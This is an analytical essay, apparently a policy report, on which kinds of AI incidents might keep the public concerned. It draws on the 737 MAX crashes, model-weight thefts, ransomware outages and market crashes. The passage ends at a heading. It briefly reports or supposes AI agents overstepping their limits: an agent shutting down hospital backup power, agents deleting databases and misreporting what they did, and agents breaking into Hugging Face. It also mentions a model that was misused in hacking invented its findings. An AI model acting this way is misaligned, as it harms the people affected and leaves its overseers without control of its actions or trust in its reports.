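The Boeing 737 MAX is the closest example of automated control causing mass death. One of these airliners crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and the software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

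MCAS followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the dispute over blame resembled the arguments about agents. After the first crash, many people suspected the airline's maintenance or its pilots. Those explanations became much harder to believe after a second crash with the same pattern, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. Investigators had flight recorders and a deadline, since international rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days. Ethiopia published its preliminary report after 25 days, far sooner than the 70-day median in Manifold's ledger.

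Concern was still measurable almost two years after the second crash. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of December 2020, pollsters reminded Americans of the 737 MAX's safety problems, and 57% then said they would be unlikely to fly on one. The reminder may have raised that figure, and people who say they will avoid an aircraft often don't check which one they have booked. There is no poll from before the crashes, so we can't calculate what share of the rise in concern remained.

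Travelers could still act on the worry years later. The travel site Kayak lets people exclude the 737 MAX from their searches, and it reported that use of this filter rose 15-fold in January 2024, after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, though few people may have used the filter before then. The panel came off because bolts were missing, which had nothing to do with software. The accident's link to the earlier crashes was the aircraft and, above all, Boeing.

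The official response also focused mostly on the company and its regulator. In 2020 Congress changed how the government certifies new aircraft. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States in January 2021, and victims' families fought for years against the deals that spared it a trial. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025, the same month a Chicago jury awarded one victim's family more than $28 million. Software got much less of the blame. President Donald Trump complained after the second crash that planes were becoming too complex to fly, but no lasting campaign against automated flight followed.

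An AI disaster could go the same way, with people staying angry at one careless company for years but barely changing how they see the technology. One good reason to expect a different result is that few passengers in 2018 had ever worried about flight-control software, whereas an AI disaster would confirm an existing worry, as Kingdon thought influential disasters usually do.

### The accident that would matter most

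Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage its power and ventilation. The agent shuts down a backup system to clear a fault, the main supply fails, and ten patients die. The hospital's logs contain the command and the reasoning the agent wrote before issuing it. Similar incidents would include an explosion that an agent causes at a chemical plant, killing people who live nearby, or a fire in an office tower where an agent has locked the doors.

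The victims are bystanders, so nobody could blame them for failing to keep better backups. They die in one place on one night, which gives reporters a specific scene and date to cover. The logs matter most, because without them the deaths could be reported as the result of a power failure, like the hospital deaths that critics of warning shots describe. Agents often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, so newspapers could quote it as they quote the transcripts in chatbot cases.

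A record of the commands an agent ran would be much stronger evidence than the agent's own account afterwards. The PocketOS agent's "confession" spread widely, but a language model can produce a fluent explanation that doesn't match what caused its behavior. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be restored.

A second accident might have more effect than the first, as the second 737 MAX crash did. The same model can run in thousands of buildings, so two similar failures would suggest that all those buildings were at risk. Governments might then order operators to switch the agent off everywhere, and many more people would notice its absence.

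### Ratings for three kinds of damage

The first row is the rating for this incident type, because the scoring rule assumes a case serious enough to lead the national news, though not that the logs become public quickly. The other two rows show how much the result depends on what the agent or robot damages.

| Version | Scale | Visibility | Attributability | Victim profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
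| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, plant or hospital accident that kills about ten bystanders | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 | 3.7 |
| Industrial robot that kills one worker | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Deleted company database | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.1 |

Attributability is the least certain rating in the first row. If the operator released clear logs within days, a 4 would be reasonable, and the means would rise to 4.0 and 3.9. If the operator disclosed as little as most companies in Manifold's ledger, a 2 would be more realistic, and the means would fall to 3.5 and 3.3.

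## Would the theft of an AI model become a public scandal?

The leaks and thefts of AI models so far have worried officials much more than the public, although security specialists consider the theft of a model's weights one of the worst things that could happen to an AI company. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. After a theft, the owner's copy still works and customers notice nothing. Any harm comes later, from whoever uses the stolen copy, whereas a hospital accident that kills ten people in one night does immediate and obvious harm.

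### Why specialists worry about a file

Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished model is a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about four and a half hours (2 trillion bytes × 8 ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds). *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, listed 38 ways to steal such a file, from bribing employees to getting into the building.

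The owner can't supervise a stolen copy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic was able to ban people who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development partly because the model runs on a system the company oversees. A thief would run the weights on computers the company doesn't control and could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor, told CBS News that once people have a model's weights, its safeguards are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models whose makers release the weights, but the same is true of a stolen copy.

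A thief gains only so much from a stolen model. Running a large model takes many expensive chips, so a government could use one more easily than a criminal gang could. A stolen model also loses value as newer ones come out. If people can already download a free model that is nearly as capable, it is harder to convince them that a theft has put them in danger.

### Leaks and thefts since 2023

No published poll appears to have measured public reaction to any of the following cases. This is weak evidence that few people were talking about them, since pollsters often ask about what is in the news.

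The closest thing to a complete theft was the leak of Meta's LLaMA language models. Meta offered them to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the internet forum 4chan. In June two US senators wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks, and warned of fraud and malware. Nobody has publicly traced a major crime to the leaked copies. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, which made it hard to stay outraged about the leak.

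Also in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions, but didn't reach the systems that held the models. Executives told the staff in April but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual. *The New York Times* revealed the breach in July 2024, and no large campaign or investigation appears to have followed.

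Anthropic had a similar weakness in October 2026, when security testers got into its Slack, which staff use for messages, through flaws in other companies' products. In the AI newsletter *AI #192*, thezvi called this the scariest of the recent hacks, but added that testers had carried out most of the important ones and had done no major damage.

Linwei Ding's case had a named insider, a trial and a foreign rival. Over about a year from May 2022, Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files to his own cloud account. The files described the chips and software of the supercomputers Google uses to train AI models, but didn't include a model itself. He was also setting up a company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

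A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The FBI said such theft "threatens our technological edge", according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew he would benefit the Chinese government. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard sentence for the remaining counts was zero to six months, and that the judge gave him one day less than a year. The court had reduced the theft to a fairly minor property crime, but the government still treated it as a matter of national security. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

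Rivals can also copy what a model does without obtaining its weights, by training their own model on its answers. This technique, called *distillation*, is normal, but AI companies object when competitors use it on their models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

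The main harm the agencies describe is a smaller American lead in AI, which is unlikely to anger most people. Distillation may even benefit them by making good models cheaper. AI companies may also get little sympathy when their models are copied, because they have copied other people's work. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

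### Stolen weights and stolen driver's licenses

In October 2026 criminals twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies. They got both model data and personal data, so the coverage gives a rough idea of which interests people more. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* mentions "incomplete model weights and datasets" well below the news about Uber's drivers. Other headlines, such as *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026), were also about customers. The theft of unfinished models from unnamed customers is admittedly minor, and the theft of the complete weights of Claude or ChatGPT would get far more attention.

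The reported number of affected Uber drivers kept rising. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reported 7,870 from three states, ITPro reported at least 16,236, and Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reported more than 149,000. State laws require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose, and many states also collect the totals, which gives reporters a reason to return to the story. The theft of model weights rarely triggers a duty to notify anyone. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires developers to report a theft of weights to the state only if it leads to death or injury.

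The criminals probably wanted to use AI models at someone else's expense. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes a wave of attacks in which hackers take over a company's access to AI models and resell it. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. This kind of theft causes immediate harm, but the harm is a bill that a business has to deal with.

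The breach also harmed users of Cursor, a coding company whose access key Fireworks had exposed. An attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, found passwords in them, and eventually planted a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace. At most 5,000 users received it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Few people outside the industry would trace that harm back to Fireworks, and harm from a stolen model could be just as hard to trace.

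### What Equifax and Snowden had

In 2017 hackers took personal data, including Social Security numbers, on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax. The company discovered the breach on July 29 and announced it on September 7. In between, an executive who had worked out what was happening sold his shares, and later went to prison for it. The chief executive left within three weeks of the announcement. The next year Congress made credit freezes free, and in 2019 Equifax agreed to pay up to $700 million.

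Even so, the breach didn't noticeably increase fear of identity theft. In Gallup's October 2017 crime survey, about two-thirds of Americans worried about it at least occasionally, much the same as in 2009. People were evidently angry at Equifax over a danger they already worried about.

The Snowden disclosures had a clearer effect on public opinion. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists secret documents showing that the agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk. Three months earlier the director of national intelligence had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

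Pew Research Center had been asking whether anti-terrorism policies went too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough in protecting the country. The share answering "too far" rose from 32% in October 2010 to 47% in July 2013, then fell to 35% by September 2014, as the Islamic State group was seizing territory in Iraq and Syria. After 14 months, 3 of the 15 points gained, or 20%, remained. This figure is rough because the first poll came almost three years before the disclosures. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after most of the rise had disappeared.

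| Case | Personal data | Named insider | Concealment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equifax | About 147 million people | An executive who sold shares | 40 days before the announcement |
| Snowden | Phone records of millions | Snowden himself | An official's false denial to the Senate |
| LLaMA leak | None | None | None |
| OpenAI's messages | None known | None | More than a year |
| Linwei Ding | None | Ding | From Google, not from the public |
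| Distillation | None | None | Rivals disguised their accounts |
| Fireworks AI | At least 149,000 people | None | None known |

One of these features alone is apparently not enough to cause a national scandal. OpenAI kept its breach quiet for longer than Equifax did, and Ding's case involved an insider and a trial, but neither became one. Personal data probably matters most, because its theft affects readers directly. The Fireworks breach exposed the data of only about a thousandth as many people as Equifax's, which may be why coverage stayed in the technology press. There are too few cases to separate the effects of the three features.

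Snowden's case also differs from the others because people were angrier about what the documents revealed than about the theft. Stolen messages from an AI company could have the same effect if they showed executives hiding a danger, as Frances Haugen's documents did with Instagram. A model's weights are billions of numbers that reveal nothing about what anyone knew, so their theft would embarrass the company less than the theft of its internal messages.

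### Spies, and an attack that came later

The theft of the atomic bomb's design is the best evidence that a theft of information can become a lasting scandal. Spies passed the design to the Soviet Union in the 1940s, but the United States still had its own bombs and had lost nothing that people could see. In September 1949, President Truman announced that the Soviets had tested a bomb. British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs a few months later, and the trial and execution of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg kept the story in the news until 1953.

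A foreign government's theft of an AI model might alarm people in a similar way. About four in ten Americans named China as the greatest threat to their country in a 2025 Pew survey, so many voters would already have a way to interpret the news. The US agencies warned in September that copied capabilities could strengthen military forces and cyberattacks, according to The Tribune's *US NSA and other agencies warn China AI firms copying capabilities*. Officials could act on such fears without much public pressure, as they did with the sanctions over Ding.

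But the bomb test was clear evidence, and the public already feared the weapon. A sudden improvement in a Chinese model would be harder to interpret, because Chinese engineers might simply have done good work. In 2024, researchers from institutions including China's Academy of Military Science described a military intelligence tool they had built on an early Llama model, and few Americans seem to have noticed. Foreign involvement can also emerge too late to affect the public's first reaction. In February 2020, the United States charged four members of China's military with the Equifax hack, nearly two and a half years after the public learned of it.

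People would see the theft of a model differently if the model were then used in an attack, but they would have others to blame besides the developer. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, relied on a hacking tool that had apparently come from the NSA. An anonymous group had published the tool a month earlier. Microsoft's president criticized the agency for stockpiling software flaws. Others blamed the hospitals for not installing an available update, and the US government later blamed North Korea.

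Investigators would also need to prove that the attackers had used the stolen model. The owner would have no logs of its use, because the thieves would run it on their own machines. The proof might come from a seized computer or from intelligence that a government didn't want to publish. If the proof did become public, people would ask what the company knew about the theft and whom it had told. People asked similar questions about OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

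### How model theft scores

The ratings are for a case in which a foreign state has stolen the complete weights of a leading model and no attack has followed. The second column is a guess at how national-security officials would see the same event. Only the public ratings count toward the ranking.

| Criterion | Public | Officials | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | 2 | 4 | The owner might lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and officials would add the lost national lead |
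| Visibility | 2 | 4 | Everyone understands theft, but it takes technical knowledge or a briefing to see the danger |
| Attributability | 3 | 4 | The thieves took an AI model, but many people would blame spies or poor security |
| Victim profile | 1 | 3 | The public would see a technology company as the victim, and officials would see the country |

The public ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 1 have an arithmetic mean of 2.0 and a geometric mean of about 1.9. The officials' means are 3.75 and 3.7. If most of the public also came to see the country as a victim, the public rating for victim profile could reasonably rise from 1 to 2, which would raise the public means to 2.25 and 2.2.

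An attack that killed about ten bystanders, with public proof that the attackers had used the stolen model, could score 3 for scale, 4 for visibility, 3 for attributability and 5 for victim profile. Its two mean scores would be 3.75 and 3.7, the same as for a fatal accident caused by an AI agent. However, much of the public's concern would be about the attack itself.

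## Why does outrage over cyberattacks fade, and would AI change that?

If a foreign government used a stolen AI model to cut off a city's electricity, most people would see it as another cyberattack. In recent years hackers have shut down a fuel pipeline, stopped London hospitals from testing blood and prevented American pharmacies from billing insurers. Each attack led the news for a while and some prompted new rules, but none seems to have kept much of the public angry. AI could make such attacks more frequent and more damaging without making people any more likely to blame AI.

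### Three attacks and an accident

The attacks on Colonial Pipeline, Change Healthcare and Synnovis all used *ransomware*, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident with a similar reach.

| Event | Disruption | Known deaths | Official response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonial Pipeline, US, May 2021 | The main East Coast fuel line closed for five days | None | Security orders for pipelines, and a 2022 law on reporting attacks |
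| Change Healthcare, US, February 2024 | Pharmacies and hospitals couldn't process insurance claims for weeks | None confirmed | Proposed security rules for health data |
| Synnovis, London, June 2024 | Hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments and 1,700 procedures | One | A 2025 bill covering more suppliers of essential services |
| CrowdStrike, worldwide, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | None confirmed | A congressional hearing |

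Some of the harm from the Colonial Pipeline attack came from the public's reaction. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and at the worst point about seven in ten gas stations in North Carolina had run out of gas.

In June 2025, a year after the cyberattack on Synnovis, which tests blood for several London hospitals, one of the hospital trusts confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption. A long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors. By then the attack was no longer news, and the explanation was too complicated for people to see the hackers as killers.

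A faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software caused the outage. The Express Tribune's *Global cyber outage disrupts flights and businesses worldwide* reported that American, Delta, United and Allegiant had grounded flights, and that the outage also affected banks, media and telecoms in Australia. France's cybersecurity agency said the same day that it had no evidence of an attack, according to The Express Tribune's *'No evidence' global IT outage is a cyberattack'* (2024). Two days later President Joe Biden abandoned his campaign for re-election, so the outage shared the news with one of the biggest political stories of the year.

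### What the polls recorded

No pollster appears to have asked the same question before, just after and a year after any of these events, so we can't calculate how much of any rise in concern lasted. The closest to a before-and-after comparison is for Colonial. In Gallup's February surveys, a little over eight in ten Americans called cyberterrorism a critical threat in 2021, three months before the attack, and about as many did in 2023.

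An AP-NORC poll in September 2021 also found that about nine in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about hacking. By then criminals had also attacked the meat company JBS and the software supplier Kaseya, both within about eight weeks of the Colonial attack. Worry was very high both before and after these attacks. Attention to any particular attack fades, but stated fear of cyberattacks doesn't seem to fade much.

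Victims of the Change Healthcare breach had a direct reason to be angry. Hackers took data on about 190 million people, more than in the Equifax breach. The company's owner, UnitedHealth, became a target of public fury in December 2024, after a gunman killed the head of its insurance business, but people mostly complained about denied claims rather than stolen records.

### Why people move on

The simplest reason outrage fades is that service returns. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, and nearly all the affected computers were working again within ten days. An air traffic control failure in Britain in September 2026 affected hundreds of thousands of passengers, according to *UK rules out cyberattack after major flight disruptions* (Reynoso, 2026). The effects of such a failure can outlast the fault because planes and crews are in the wrong places, as an expert at Loughborough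 University explained at the time, but even passengers stranded for two nights eventually get home.

The losses are also insured or widely spread. The British retailer Marks & Spencer, which had to stop online orders for weeks after an attack in 2025, received £100 million from its insurers. One estimate put the direct cost of the CrowdStrike outage to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, but hundreds of companies shared it. Few households could identify a large, permanent loss of their own.

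People also have nobody nearby to stay angry at. The groups behind the three ransomware attacks are Russian-speaking and largely beyond the reach of American and British courts. Without a defendant, there is no trial to bring the attacks back into the news, as lawsuits have done for chatbots. Even attacks attributed to a wartime enemy can fade from attention quickly. Attacks on water systems and supermarket refrigeration earlier in 2026 were blamed on Iran, but Hudson Valley Post's *New York Leaders Respond After Major Tech Outages Raise Fears* mentions them only as background to a later story.

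Finally, cyberattacks are familiar. Gallup found in 2025 that nearly nine in ten US adults thought foreign governments were likely to use AI to attack the country, and in October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems. When people already expect attacks, another one has low signal value unless it does something earlier ones did not.

### What AI adds to an attack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people made only a few of the important decisions. It also said Claude had sometimes overstated its findings or invented login details, so the hackers still had to check its work.

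Specialists and politicians argued about the report, but it didn't cause a public scandal. Senator Chris Murphy warned that AI would "destroy us" without urgent regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. Some security researchers complained that the report contained too little technical evidence for others to check its claims. China denied involvement. AI's salience in Gallup's polls stayed very low over the following six months. The victims were organizations, most of them unnamed, and no service stopped working.

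The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since found that the strongest ones can complete long attacks on simulated company networks without human help, which earlier models could not do. Simulated networks are usually easier targets than real ones because nobody is actively defending them. The results are still a reason to expect that attackers will need less skill and fewer people, and that attacks will become more common.

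None of this makes AI easier for the public to see. A power cut feels the same whether a person or a model planned it, and the evidence is in logs that few people will read. The Colonial Pipeline attack would probably have caused the same lines at gas stations if an AI agent had carried it out.

AI could matter more if no human attacker were directing it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If an American company's agents shut down a pipeline, the public would have an identifiable company to blame, state governments could sue it, and families could testify against it. That would remove one of the main reasons people forget cyberattacks, but such an incident would be closer to an accident caused by an AI agent than to the attacks people now fear.

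### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a run of failures in the United States tested whom people blame when they don't know the cause. Microsoft's email and other office services went down first, on November 12. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and about 12,000 flights were canceled (Edwards, 2026, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). It was the longest nationwide stop since September 11, 2001, according to The Straits Times (2026, *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*).

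On Monday, customers of JPMorgan Chase and several other large banks had trouble reaching their accounts. On Tuesday, Apple, Marriott and an internal network for classified communications at the National Security Agency (NSA) had failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

The organizations gave separate and fairly dull explanations:

| Organization | Explanation |
| --- | --- |
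| Microsoft | An earlier upgrade to its network capacity |
| FAA | A router installation in Arkansas, with the exact root cause still unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| NSA | Routine maintenance |

The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, offered a more dramatic explanation, telling Fox News that a technology expert had suggested "super intelligence" could be responsible. Edwards treats the phrase as another name for AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking*, presents the idea as Mullin's own and quotes him saying, "I believe that it's the SI." Both accounts could be right, since Mullin may have repeated the expert's theory and also believed it.

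Mullin was describing AI tools that rewrite code faster than old systems can cope with, not an AI that had decided to attack the country. He compared the process to changing one part of a house and finding that everything else has to change too. He was "98 percent" sure that no cyberattack was involved, according to Tangermann's *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing Trying to Explain* (2026). On November 18, he and senior intelligence and FBI officials told a House committee that they had found no evidence of a coordinated attack, Fox 5 DC reports in *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*.

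AI could more plausibly have contributed through rushed software fixes. Companies now use it to find flaws in their own software, then hurry to fix them before attackers find them too. Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Fox 5 DC that companies sometimes do this too quickly "and end up breaking the systems". Senator Mark Warner and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, made similar arguments.

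This theory fits some of the failures better than others. In *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*, Al-Aqidi attributes the NSA's problem to a software patch. But a capacity upgrade at Microsoft and a new router at the FAA don't sound like urgent security fixes. Herbert Lin of Stanford University told the Los Angeles Times that a common agent behind all the failures seemed very unlikely but couldn't be ruled out. Other experts thought so many failures in a week were very unlikely to be a coincidence.

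### What did the public believe?

Many Americans rejected the official account, but polls don't show how many blamed AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* describes a survey of 1,050 likely voters on November 18, 19 and 22, in which 46% thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on US infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% weren't sure. Those answers add up to 100%, so respondents couldn't choose AI or a badly managed upgrade. Some of the 46% may have picked the cyberattack only because six failures in a week didn't feel like a coincidence.

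Democrats and Republicans were about equally suspicious, although the president had told reporters that everything was fine. Conservative HQ's *Are Tech Outages Just Glitches, Or Part Of A Plan?* reports that 48% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans suspected a coordinated attack. The parties differed much more on the risk of human extinction from AI.

The best evidence that people blamed AI for the outages is indirect. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that many were quick to blame it, and mentions reports that automated accounts on social media had spread the theory. Cato campaigns against heavy regulation and gives no figure for how many people believed the theory. Cybersecurity experts interviewed for Fox 5 Atlanta's *FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial* doubted that malfunctioning or rogue AI was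 responsible.

If nearly half of voters suspect hackers when officials say there were none, they will probably also suspect hackers first after a real attack that depends on AI. They would initially blame Russia, China, Iran or criminals. A company or an intelligence agency would disclose AI's role later, when most people had already settled on an explanation. A senior official who blames AI on television may bring it to public attention sooner, but Mullin's remark shows the risk for anyone who wants the public to take AI seriously. If investigators eventually find ordinary faults, the next official who blames AI may get less attention.

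People did react strongly in the short term. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* describes a rush for water, batteries and long-lasting food at Costco, where most of the expensive generators had sold out online by November 15. Al-Aqidi reports that false warnings of a nationwide blackout spread on social media.

Polls taken afterwards suggest that cybersecurity became slightly more important to voters. In Stagwell's *November Harvard Caps / Harris Poll* (2026), its importance rose 4 points from October, while the Iran conflict's fell 4. Inflation and the economy remained the top issues. This is one of the few cases with a poll from just before the event, so asking the same question again by late 2027 could show how much of the rise has lasted, if the 4 points aren't just sampling error.

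YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) found that 65% were worried about major cyberattacks on US computer systems, but only 27% were very worried. The poll ran from November 20 to 23 (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), only a week after the longest ground stop in 25 years.

### What could make concern last

Deaths are the most obvious thing that could sustain outrage, but the London case shows that a death has little effect if people learn of it late and it has several causes. An attack would probably have to kill many people in a way that relatives and doctors recognized at the time, for example by disabling equipment in several intensive-care units on the same night. If the victims died because ambulances took longer or test results came late, researchers might need months to estimate how many there were.

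Weeks without power or water would keep the public concerned longer than a few deaths would, because people couldn't return to normal life and forget. No known cyberattack has caused an outage close to that long. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but workers restored it within hours by going to the substations and switching it back on by hand. To cause a longer blackout, attackers would have to damage equipment or keep getting back in.

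Long blackouts kill people. After a winter storm in February 2021 left more than 4 million Texas homes without electricity, the state counted 246 deaths, from causes such as cold and carbon monoxide poisoning. Most of these people died separately, and the final official count took almost a year. If an attack caused a blackout of the same size, the public would therefore notice the disruption more than the deaths. But unlike the storm, an attack would have a culprit, and people would have reason to worry that the culprit might do it again.

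Repeated attacks could also keep people concerned, and AI makes them more likely because one group could attack many targets at once. But if each attack is minor, people may get used to short outages, as they have to data breaches. Concern seems most likely to last if the attacks keep getting worse, or if people have to change their habits, for example by storing water or keeping cash at home.

None of these would automatically make people worry about AI. A government that blamed Iran for a two-week blackout could probably hold public attention for years, but the debate would be about Iran. To shift the debate to AI, campaigners would need clear proof that the attackers couldn't have succeeded without it. AI's supporters could reply, as Cato already does, that AI also finds and fixes the flaws that attackers use.

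### How infrastructure attacks score

The first row is the rating for this incident type. It is for an AI-assisted attack with the reach and cost of the CrowdStrike outage, and services that return within days. The second row is for an attack that causes about two weeks without power in winter and at least 1,000 deaths.

| Version | Scale | Visibility | Attributability | Victim profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
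| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disruption for several days | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 | 3.1 |
| Long winter blackout | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

Scale scores 4 in the first row because $5.4 billion is closer by ratio to $10 billion than to $1 billion. An attack that cost $1 billion would score 3 for scale, which would lower the means to 3.0 and 2.9. Victim profile scores 3 because the victims are blameless and there are very many of them, but most are anonymous.

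Attributability is the most important rating to check. If the developer confirmed within days that its model had run the attack, a rating of 3 would be reasonable. The means would then rise to 3.5 in the first row and to 4.25 and 4.2 in the second.

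## Would the public blame AI for a market crash?

American share prices fell sharply in November 2026, the same month as the outages, and almost every explanation mentioned AI. Investors doubted that AI companies would earn enough to justify their share prices. A crash in which AI systems do the selling would have a different cause, but it would also shrink people's retirement savings. People who want to blame AI for lost savings could therefore mean several things.

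### Three events that people could confuse

| Event | What happens | Closest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-trading crash | Automated systems sell together and drive prices down | The Flash Crash of May 2010, with much simpler software |
| Slump in AI shares | Investors lose faith in the profits of AI companies | November 2026 |
| Hoax sell-off | Traders react to a convincing fake | The fake Pentagon explosion of May 2023 |

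On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.36%. The seven biggest technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in value that day, according to Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout*. President Trump told people who had voted for Democrats, "you only have yourselves to blame". Analysts quoted in Scripps News' *What's really behind Wall Street's post-election whiplash* cited the election winners' promises to restrict data centers.

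Two weeks later the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, had its worst week since March 2020. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) lists higher interest rates, the election and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive among the causes. Someone who lost money that week might resent the AI industry for years without becoming more afraid of AI systems.

The Pentagon hoax was over much faster. On May 22, 2023, a picture, probably made with AI, of an explosion near the building spread on Twitter, helped by a verified account posing as Bloomberg News. The S&P 500 slipped by about 0.3%. Local firefighters soon said there had been no explosion, and the index recovered within minutes. Unlike deepfake fraud against individuals, the hoax left hardly anyone with a loss they could identify.

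A hoaxer doesn't need AI to move the market, either. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a one-sentence report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 briefly lost about $136 billion, a bigger fall than the Pentagon image caused. After a larger hoax of this kind, people could reasonably blame the hoaxer, the social network or the traders who didn't check the report.

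### How AI trading could cause a crash

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could amplify market swings if they respond similarly to the same triggers, Seers (2026) reports. Such a crash would develop in four steps:

1. **Similar decisions.** Many firms build their agents on the same few models and give them similar data and goals. A piece of bad news leads most of the agents to the same conclusion.
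2. **Simultaneous selling.** The agents try to sell within seconds of each other. There aren't enough buyers at the current price, so the price falls.
3. **Missing buyers.** *Market makers*, firms that earn money by continually offering to buy and sell, can't tell whether the sellers know something they don't. They offer lower prices or stop trading.
4. **Forced selling.** The lower prices push other investors past their own risk limits, and they have to sell too.

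Borrowed money makes the last step worse. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $25 million of its own money and $75 million of loans. Its rules allow it to hold shares worth up to four times its own money. If the shares fall 5%, they are worth $95 million, and the fund's own money shrinks to $20 million. It can now hold only $80 million of shares, so it must sell $15 million worth while prices are falling.

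The size of the crash depends on how much further each fall pushes prices down. If every 1% fall triggers enough selling to cause another 0.5% fall, an initial drop of 2% grows to 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, or 4% in total. If every 1% fall causes another 0.8% fall, the same drop grows to 10%. If every 1% fall causes another fall of 1% or more, the selling continues until somebody halts trading or new buyers arrive. These further falls are larger when market makers withdraw, because each sale then moves the price more.

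People and simpler programs can cause all of this without AI. The Bank of England concluded that investors amplified the fall in AI shares in July 2026 by abandoning stretched positions and cutting their borrowing, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. That fall didn't spread to core markets. AI would mainly add speed and perhaps more uniform decisions.

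Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank also thinks agents could destabilize a market even if each one does what its owner intended. Investigators might then have no broken system to show the public. They would have to describe how hundreds of reasonable decisions added up to a disaster, which is much harder to explain than an agent deleting a database.

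### Do AI traders move together?

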